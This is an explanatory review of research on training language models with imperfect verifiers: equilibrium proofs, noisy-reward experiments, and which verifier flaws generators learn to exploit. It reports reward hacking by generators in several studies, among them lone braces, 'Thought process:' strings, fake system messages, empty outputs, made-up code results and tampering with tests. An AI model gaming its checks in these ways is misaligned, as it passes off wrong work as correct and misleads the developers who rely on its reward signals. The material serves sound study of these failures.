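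Hammond and Adam-Day restore the result by replacing the average with the worst case. The verifier's loss becomes its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false one. Under this loss, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads. But a finite set of examples may not include the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding another model that searches for the hardest questions.

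Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the approach on Python programs, some of which contained a bug they had inserted. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each program met its specification, using messages from GPT-4o. The two best versions, both with several rounds of messages, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the methods designed to find equilibria in which the verifier leads. They also caution against seeing the approach as "guaranteeing safety".

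### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Gradient descent may not find a good equilibrium even when one has been proved to exist. Consider a game in which the generator adjusts a number x to lower f(x, y) = xy, and the verifier adjusts a number y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0. For example, x could be how far the generator's answers exceed some neutral length, and y the verifier's penalty on extra length. If the answers are long, the verifier raises the penalty. The generator then shortens them until they are too short, and the verifier starts to favour length again.

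If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² = 1.01, and the distance by about 1.005. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). They circle the equilibrium about every 63 steps, ending each circuit about 37% further out. After 1,000 steps, they are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. A smaller η slows this down but doesn't stop it, since 1 + η² is still greater than 1.

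*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) compares simultaneous updates with alternating updates, in which the verifier responds to the generator's new position instead of its old one. With alternating updates, the players keep circling the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance (within about 3% of their starting distance in this example), although the average of their positions approaches it. Anil and colleagues used alternating updates, citing *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), which found them competitive with more sophisticated methods.

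A method called extrapolation does converge on this game. Each player calculates where a normal step would take both players, then updates from its current position using the gradient at that predicted point. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.995, so the distance halves roughly every 140 steps. Each update requires calculating two gradients.

The xy game is a hard case because when one player is at zero, nothing pulls the other towards zero. Training does settle in the single-bit problem, where Anil and colleagues' proof includes a small penalty on overconfident verdicts. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the generator, and in the experiment the verifier made five updates for each of the generator's. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the standard way to find an equilibrium in which the verifier leads is to have the generator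 learn faster instead, so that it stays close to its best response. The verifier's updates must also account for how the generator will react, which is intractable to calculate exactly for large generators.

### Forgotten exploits

A verifier can also forget how to catch earlier exploits. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, point out that a discriminator usually trains only on the current generator's samples. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new tasks, so the discriminator stops recognising earlier fakes, and the generator can return to them. Similarly, retraining might teach a verifier to reject answers that contain a certain phrase. The generator would then switch to another exploit, and several rounds later the phrase might work again.

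Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed this on artificial data that formed eight clusters around a circle. The discriminator at step 3,500 classified fake samples from step 3,000 as real, and the generator's output rotated around the circle indefinitely. They say the discriminator forgets because its updates use no samples from earlier generators and because what it learns about the current samples may not help with the old ones. On photographs of faces, a convolutional discriminator (a type designed for images) forgot less than a simpler network had on handwritten digits, and the generator produced recognisable faces. On a more varied set of images, training did not converge.

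An obvious remedy is to keep the old samples. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier method that filled half of each training batch with outputs from past generators, on the grounds that a generated image is always fake. The method transfers well to verifiers because a wrong answer to a maths problem also stays wrong. *DeepSeekMath* uses a mild version, retraining its reward model with 10% older data. But the method requires storage and leaves less room for the current generator's samples. If half the batch were split equally among 100 past generators, each would supply only 0.5% of the batch, or about one example in a batch of 256.

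Liang and colleagues instead penalised changes to the parameters that had mattered most for recognising earlier fakes, which avoids storing samples. They gave older penalties less weight, since otherwise the method could preserve the mistakes of an early, poor discriminator. They report better results on images and text with little extra computation. Both methods only protect against exploits the generator has already found, and old samples help a verifier only if their labels were right.

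### Assumptions that real models break

Soundness is a guarantee against every possible generator, but a co-trained verifier learns only from the generators that its own training produced. These generators have limited capacity and, in reinforcement learning, learn only from the outputs they sample. If none of them writes a certain kind of flawed proof, the verifier never trains on an example of it. A stronger generator, or one that starts from different training data, may write such proofs regularly. Anil and colleagues' attack on a frozen verifier partly addresses this gap by continuing to search for errors after the verifier's training ends, but the search can still miss some.

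The theorems also assume that each player makes its best possible response, but in practice each player trains for only a few steps before the other updates. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the discriminator for one step per generator update. Training it to its optimum each time would have taken too much computation and caused overfitting on a finite dataset. They acknowledge that multilayer perceptrons, the standard neural networks they used, lack theoretical guarantees, and they justify using them by their performance in practice. Good samples may be enough evidence that an image generator works, but a verifier's errors are harder to see. Anil and colleagues warn that deploying a system before confirming that it has reached an equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

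The verifier's loss also contains y, the correct answer. In a GAN, the developer already has this label, because they know which images came from the generator. In the prover-verifier game, someone has to know whether each claim is true, and Hammond and Adam-Day likewise assume a set of labelled examples. When the answers aren't known, developers can get labels from experts or a second model, or they can train on easier tasks with known answers and hope that the verifier's rule carries over to harder ones. If a second model supplies the labels and consistently approves a certain kind of wrong answer, co-training teaches the verifier to approve it too, and even a perfect equilibrium would be sound only relative to that model's labels.

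## The view that most verifier errors do little harm

On the third view, training can work even with a flawed verifier. If the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, correct outputs receive more reward on average, and training combines the effects of many thousands of verdicts. A mistaken verdict pushes the generator the wrong way for one step, but later verdicts on similar outputs push it back. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly flipped some of a reliable checker's verdicts.

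### How random errors scale the learning signal

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A wrong output then earns a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). A correct output does so with a probability of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR). The difference between their expected rewards, which statisticians call Youden's index, is

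$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, a wrong output receives an average reward of 0.2 and a correct one 0.9, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random.

The generator learns from the difference between each reward and the group's mean. If it answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the mean reward under this verifier is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. On average, a correct answer then scores 0.49 above the mean and a wrong one 0.21 below it. Under a perfect verifier, these differences would be 0.70 and 0.30. The verifier's errors therefore reduce both differences to 70% of what they would be, but correct answers still score above the mean on average and wrong ones below it.

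As Gupta and Joshi point out, this scaling is exact only if the algorithm does nothing but subtract the mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the errors change too. Rad and colleagues show that the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong outputs becomes J/σ. In the example, the errors leave about two-thirds of the clean gap, close to the 70% given by J alone. But on a question that the generator answers correctly only 1% of the time, they leave about a quarter of the clean gap in groups of 64. A perfect verifier gives a rare success on such a question a very large advantage because few other outputs are rewarded. This verifier also rewards some wrong outputs, which makes that advantage much smaller.

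Rad and colleagues use this gap to model a whole training run. In the simplest case, with one correct and one wrong answer, the probability p of the wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, the wrong answer dies out. At zero, the generator only drifts at random, and below zero, the wrong answer takes over. The size of J affects only the speed, so a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. With several wrong answers, the model predicts that training evens out their probabilities as it reduces their total, so no single wrong answer comes to dominate. Exploitation would look like the opposite.

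The prediction that noise changes only the speed of training assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty towards the reference model. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so the generator ends up with a higher share of wrong answers however long it trains.

### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python. They used 10,239 problems with unit tests and flipped the pass-or-fail verdicts at chosen rates. They trained with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the generator solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

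| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose at every positive J, barely changed when J was zero, and fell to almost nothing when J was negative. At a J of 0.7, the generator gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with noise-free verdicts. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The experiment supports the prediction about the direction of change but doesn't show whether noisy runs eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about that.

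Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested a J closer to zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, the generator failed to learn, as the model predicts for a J of zero.

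Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, they flipped every test result for its whole group of outputs with a chosen probability. They scored the generator on 90 other problems using the true results. Late in training, its average score was 0.890 with clean rewards, and it stayed within one percentage point of that at every tested flip rate up to 20%. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. At 40%, the best score in each run averaged 0.817, against 0.900 with clean rewards.

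These averages come from three to six runs per setting. At flip rates up to 20%, the uncertainty is larger than the differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the loss in the best scores is clear, with an interval of 3.0 to 13.7 points. Despite their title, Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general threshold below which errors are safe.

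### Where the tolerance runs out

Reversing every verdict in a group is an unusually mild error. In a group of eight where the verifier accepts one answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Reversing all eight verdicts changes only the signs. If this happens with probability p, each answer's average advantage is 1 − 2p times its error-free value, or 60% of it when p is 20%. If all eight answers are wrong, reversing the verdicts makes the verifier accept all of them, and the group produces no update.

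Flipping individual verdicts changes the ranking within the group. At a flip rate of 10%, the verifier would accept at least one answer in 57% of groups whose eight answers are all wrong, and a lone accepted answer would get the full 2.65. Plesner and colleagues tested both kinds of flip at this rate on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Flipping whole groups lowered the best score by 0.5 to 0.9 points, while flipping single outputs or single test results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. They ran most of these settings only once or twice.

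A judge that reads one answer at a time could easily misjudge one answer and not the next, which would resemble the more harmful kind of flip. Real errors may fall between the two kinds. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a rule-based checker whose failures had a correlation of 0.53 across the eight outputs for a question, though some questions may be harder to check than others.

Tolerance for verifier errors also depends on the generator. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theoretical model predicts only slower learning. Noise may not be the whole cause, because a Llama 3.1 8B model that Plesner and colleagues trained with clean rewards was also unstable. Its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

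Qwen models can improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen2.5 model, but part of its rise to 72% may also have had little to do with the rewards.

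Training settings also affect how much harm verifier errors do. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without the usual clipping, which limits the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in these runs, and that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

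False positives and false negatives can also do different amounts of harm at the same J. In Rad and colleagues' table, training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs led to 16.0% accuracy, while training with one that accepted 70% of wrong programs led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues suggest that this fits their formula for late training, in which wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives. But under that formula, the verifier with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse.

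The J/σ formula gives a better explanation for early training. When the generator is right 12.8% of the time, rewards from a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers have a σ of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the strict verifier. The gap in advantage is therefore 0.68 for the lenient verifier and 1.56 for the strict one. In groups of eight the difference is much smaller (about 0.60 against 0.75), because the strict verifier rejects every answer in nearly three-quarters of groups. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two rates, but they applied each error to a whole group, so swapping the two rates does not change the advantages. The evidence here that false positives do more harm therefore comes from one pair of settings.

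### Persistent errors in a real test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. The original tests for a popular set of Python problems, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. They accept the same wrong programs every time, so the errors do not average out as random flips do. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems, in five runs with the original tests and five with about 105 extra tests per problem instead. Each run lasted 400 steps. Before seeing any results, Zhang registered a rule that the leaky tests would count as harmless only if the data ruled out a loss of more than 1.5 percentage points on new problems.

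The copy trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new problems, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, it did 0.20 points worse. The upper limit on the loss at 95% confidence was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. But training had improved accuracy on these problems by only about 2 points under either set of tests, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement.

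False positives made up 14.5% of the accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The generator received reward for wrong programs but did not learn to write more of them. Samples from the untrained model contained the same kinds of mistake. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and judged 48% to be actually wrong. The others had failed the extra tests for reasons such as defects in those tests. In two other small models, the share of false positives stayed flat or declined.

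Zhang could also predict which problems the false positives would appear on. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Each flaw affected only one problem, as a wrong entry in an answer key would.

### Random errors and learnable errors

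Critics of the third view object that random flips are the wrong test for a learned verifier, because its errors are often systematic and a generator can learn them. Plesner and colleagues tested a learned verifier by replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. The smaller judge lowered the score by about 20 points, while reversing 30% of groups at random had lowered it by about 2. They ran each judge only once and did not identify what the generator had learned to do.

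The same distinction limits corrections based on known error rates. If a developer knows both rates, subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J gives the correct average rewards. In the example with a J of 0.7, an accepted output would count as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29, which average to 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added two corrections that use error rates to GRPO, and both improved results under artificial and real verifier noise. But Gupta and Joshi report that one of them failed in a later experiment, even with the true rates, when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes.

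Defenders of the third view reply that a systematic error matters only if the generator triggers it often enough. The leaky tests' behavior is consistent with this, since their errors were systematic but false positives did not spread.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that the harm from a verifier's errors also depends on how many questions share the same error. They trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the questions. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this average to 2.5%, because each time the verifier rejected an answer to one question, the model also became less likely to give that answer to others. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer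 to all 64 questions, the average ended at 16%, although the verifier's false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

That second average is unstable because one of the ten runs reached 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below the start. With a learning rate three times as high, however, all ten runs ended with more wrong answers among those accepted than at the start. Li and colleagues also compared two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy.

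## Which errors a generator finds

The first and third views disagree about whether a generator finds a verifier's flaws, and there are examples supporting each. Generators exploited judges that accepted "Thought process:" or a lone brace, but the generator that trained on Zhang's leaky tests did not learn to exploit them. These cases differ in verifier, generator and task, so we can't tell from them what makes one flaw easier to find than another. More controlled experiments change one thing at a time.

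### Triggers planted in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that made no mistakes and added one flaw per training run. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two generators, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO and tested them on 500 new problems. One flawed checker accepted any output containing the word "python", and another accepted any output containing "Certainly".

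With the perfect checker, Qwen's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 85.6%. With the "Certainly" flaw it reached only 64.3%, and with the "python" flaw it fell to 0.6%. OLMo ended at 93.5% with the perfect checker, 54.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 2.0% with the "python" flaw. Qwen still reached 82.2% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

The two words did different amounts of harm because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the generator began with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like a program and then made up the result, because nothing was running the code. For the problem above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. In both cases, learning stalls once nearly every output contains the trigger.

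Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage a perfect verifier would give each output. If two of eight outputs are correct, A* is 1.73 for each correct output and −0.58 for each wrong one. The trigger's conditional advantage is the average of A* over S_t, so it is 0.58 if the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong output, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong ones.

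The researchers then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate OLMo training run for each. All of these phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained generator's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
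| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the generator learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared during training. The two phrases with positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off early.

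Gupta and Joshi summarize these results in a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage (whether the rewarded habit helps or hurts) times the initial frequency (how common the habit is at the start). But the losses for the four phrases don't line up neatly with their products. The product for "let me verify" is −0.008, and that run lost almost nothing, while the runs for the two phrases with positive products lost about 20 points each. Egashira and colleagues name the same two factors but don't multiply them.

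They explain that a rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage fades because true correctness does not reinforce it. This explanation is incomplete, because the flawed checker accepted every output that contained the phrase. Correct answers without the phrase earned the same reward and were more common at the start, so they may have displaced it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the study of single-digit multiplication, derives a similar effect, in which basic policy-gradient training favours the already more probable of two answers to a question when both earn equal reward.

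An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never produced the trigger word "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. Other triggers are hard for a generator to learn to produce. When the checker accepted wrong outputs of a certain length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training only slowed down. The exception was a length of about 300 tokens, which outputs also tend towards when the checker is perfect.

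Exploitation also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted wrong outputs containing "python" 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the generator did not exploit the flaw and learned almost as fast as with the perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on true correctness, so it does not change with the checker's error rate. A simpler explanation is that, at 50%, a wrong answer containing "python" earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than ordinary attempts earn once the generator solves over half the problems.

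Generators also learned to get around false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though later than with the perfect checker.

### Exposure

Egashira and colleagues knew which flaw to watch because they had put it there. The developer of a real judge may have a list of strings that the judge wrongly accepts, without knowing which of them a generator will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict this. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

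$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of outputs per training step (256 in their experiments), and p̂ is the share of the starting generator's outputs that follow the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on the pattern alone, measured as the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded outputs per step that follow the pattern at the start of training.

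The most exposed pattern need not have the highest rate of either kind. In the following example, the acceptance rates are those Lyu and colleagues measured for the judge Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and the generator's rates are invented.

| Pattern | Share of outputs | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text posing as a system message | 3.5% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.2% | 61% | 3.4 |
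| Claim that a proof exists, with no working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |

The generator writes the first pattern most often and the judge accepts the third at the highest rate, but the generator receives the most rewards for the second. If exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the generator will exploit the second pattern first.

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such patterns, most of them from the list that Huang and colleagues had compiled. Their generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of them unprompted (19 cases in 174,760 outputs). They therefore introduced the patterns by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three random seeds so that every pattern received each percentage once. This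 made a pattern common or rare regardless of how often the judges accepted it.

They then trained each generator for 300 GRPO steps with a judge as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. Some runs used hard problems, which the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and others used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. A separate answer checker recorded whether each answer was correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when its rate of wrong but accepted outputs rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

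The 36 main runs covered seven judges and included three control runs without seeding. The generator exploited the judge in 12 runs, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest acceptance rate in six of these runs and the highest share of outputs in two. In five runs it had neither.

Exposure has a smaller lead in predicting whether a generator exploits a pattern at all. In pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 84.7% for the pattern's share of outputs. A developer who knows only the judge's acceptance rates can therefore rule out most patterns.

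The score also explains why the generator in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting generators against both. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Generators exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the original model in one such run, the only one against that model in which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. In the main runs, 1.92 was the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred.

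### Predictions recorded in advance

A score can fit the runs used to develop it and fail on new ones, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In four of them, they repeated an earlier run with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do to patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the generator would exploit first in three of the four, while the judge's acceptance rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first in the original run, the generator began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

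In the other six runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one of the two rates would predict the wrong pattern. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs. But the more exposed pattern always had more than twice the exposure of the other, so these runs don't show how well the score separates patterns with similar exposure.

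Timing was harder to predict. In the main runs, exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In all six two-pattern runs, it began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate. The ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case).

In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the generator exploited one pattern and later a second, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. How often the generator wrote a pattern early in training does not predict these later switches. For one pair of patterns, the judge accepted a lone brace on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. The generator exploited the brace first, having written it far more often at the start. Once nearly every output was a brace, the average reward was close to 0.69, and an occasional "Thought process:" earned on average 0.17 more. "Thought process:" took over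 by step 300. Such a switch requires the generator to keep sampling the second pattern, and in one run the pattern the judge accepted more often had already disappeared from the generator's outputs.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, exploitation occurred only on the hard problems in seven pairs and only on the easy problems in none. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy problems, but the generator did not learn to write them more often.

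GRPO's reward scaling partly explains this. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs early in training, so an accepted output received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

The average reward of the group also matters. A lone brace that the judge accepts 63% of the time does much better than the average output on a hard problem, but no better than average on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues account for this by replacing the acceptance rate in their score with

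$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where q₀ is the share of the starting generator's outputs that the judge accepts. The adjusted score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time. It also helps to explain the failed prediction among the patched runs. Exposure had pointed to the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge accepted 26% of all outputs, so the pattern had almost nothing to gain. With a q₀ of 22% in the illustrative table, the fake system message drops from second place to last.

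The same comparison applies to the "python" trigger that worked half the time, since its average reward of 0.5 is high only while the generator gets most problems wrong. It also suggests that exploitation is most likely on tasks that the generator cannot yet do, which are the tasks where developers have most reason to use reinforcement learning. One weakness of the evidence on difficulty is that the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training with problems from a single source.

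### What seeding leaves open

None of the three control runs without seeding led to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore show which pattern a generator exploits when several are available to it, but not how patterns become available. They trained one small generator for 300 steps and looked only for patterns they already knew. All the main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned generators.

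Seeding can occur in ordinary training, because developers often fine-tune a generator on another model's outputs, which can contain exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of such outputs tampered with the test program, a form of reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on these outputs began to do the same within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Longer training could also let the generator exploit rarer patterns. Lyu and colleagues measured the generator's habits from 4,000 outputs, and a pattern that appears in none of them could still have an exposure of up to about 0.19. If their timing formula held that far outside the tested range, which nobody has checked, the generator would begin exploiting such a pattern after about 1,600 steps. An audit of this size can therefore miss flaws that the generator could exploit in a long run.

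### Flaws discovered without help

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, observed exploitation without any seeding. They trained a generator with 0.5 billion parameters for 500 steps on competition maths problems, using the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B as an accept-or-reject judge. They did this with ten random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs among the 8,000 it scored. Five of the ten runs collapsed, compared with three of ten on easier school maths problems.

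Across both sets of problems, 88% of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted were empty. In some other cases, the generator imitated the start of a chat assistant's turn. Gupta and Joshi report that the runs that collapsed to empty outputs did so within about 170 steps.

The judge and the problems were identical in all ten runs, so the verifier's error rates cannot explain why only half of them collapsed. Chance can produce such a split when an exploitable pattern is rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 follows the pattern and each step samples 16 outputs, as in this experiment. In one run out of five, the pattern would not appear in the first 100 steps. By then, the generator may have improved enough for ordinary attempts to score higher than the exploit.

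A generator with 7 billion parameters produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three runs against the same judge, all below the threshold for a collapse. Li, Wu and Liu note that this generator solved more of the problems than the smaller one and so exploited the judge less. This fits the finding about hard problems, since the same problems are easier for a larger model. But a larger generator may also write exploits that a smaller one never samples, and three runs on one task can't show which effect is stronger in general.

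### Errors shared by many questions

Lyu and colleagues measured how often a judge accepts a pattern across many problems, whereas each flaw in Zhang's leaky tests affected only one problem. Li, Pandey and Chen also ran their multiplication experiment with GRPO. The average share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when every question had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose by about 66 points when all 64 questions had the same one. The share rose instead of falling once more than about 27% of the questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

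Because all the questions share one set of parameters, the direction depends on the balance of verdicts across them. Suppose the generator gives a certain wrong answer equally often to every question, the verifier accepts that answer on a share u of the questions, and it accepts a share V of all outputs on each question. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is 1 − V above the average, and where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below. The combined push is

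$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

If the verifier accepts the answer on a quarter of the questions and accepts half of all outputs, the combined push is −0.25 and the answer becomes rarer on every question. An answer accepted on every question has a positive push until the verifier accepts everything. Because V rises during training, an answer can become more common at first and rarer later. Lyu and colleagues make the same comparison between a pattern's acceptance rate and q₀.

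To confirm that sharing was the cause, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own copy of the model. The number of questions with the same accepted wrong answer then made almost no difference. They also found that when each question had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong KL penalty kept wrong answers from declining and lowered final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The formula covers only one of several influences of similar size, and the model in this experiment had about 100,000 parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the difference between shared and isolated errors may explain why studies of larger models disagree, but they have not tested this. Zhang's results fit only partly, because the share of false positives under the leaky tests stayed level instead of falling.

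### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide

The verifier with the lower false-positive rate before training can end up with the higher one. Suppose one verifier accepts a random 5% of wrong outputs, and another accepts only one kind of wrong output, which makes up 0.1% of them before training. The first verifier's rate stays at 5% throughout training, but the second's could approach 100% if the generator learns to write that kind of output.

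Lyu and colleagues tested six of their judges on ordinary answers from the generator, and all scored between 93% and 99%. The fine-tuned verifier that accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems still scored 97.9%, because ordinary answers are hardly ever a lone brace.

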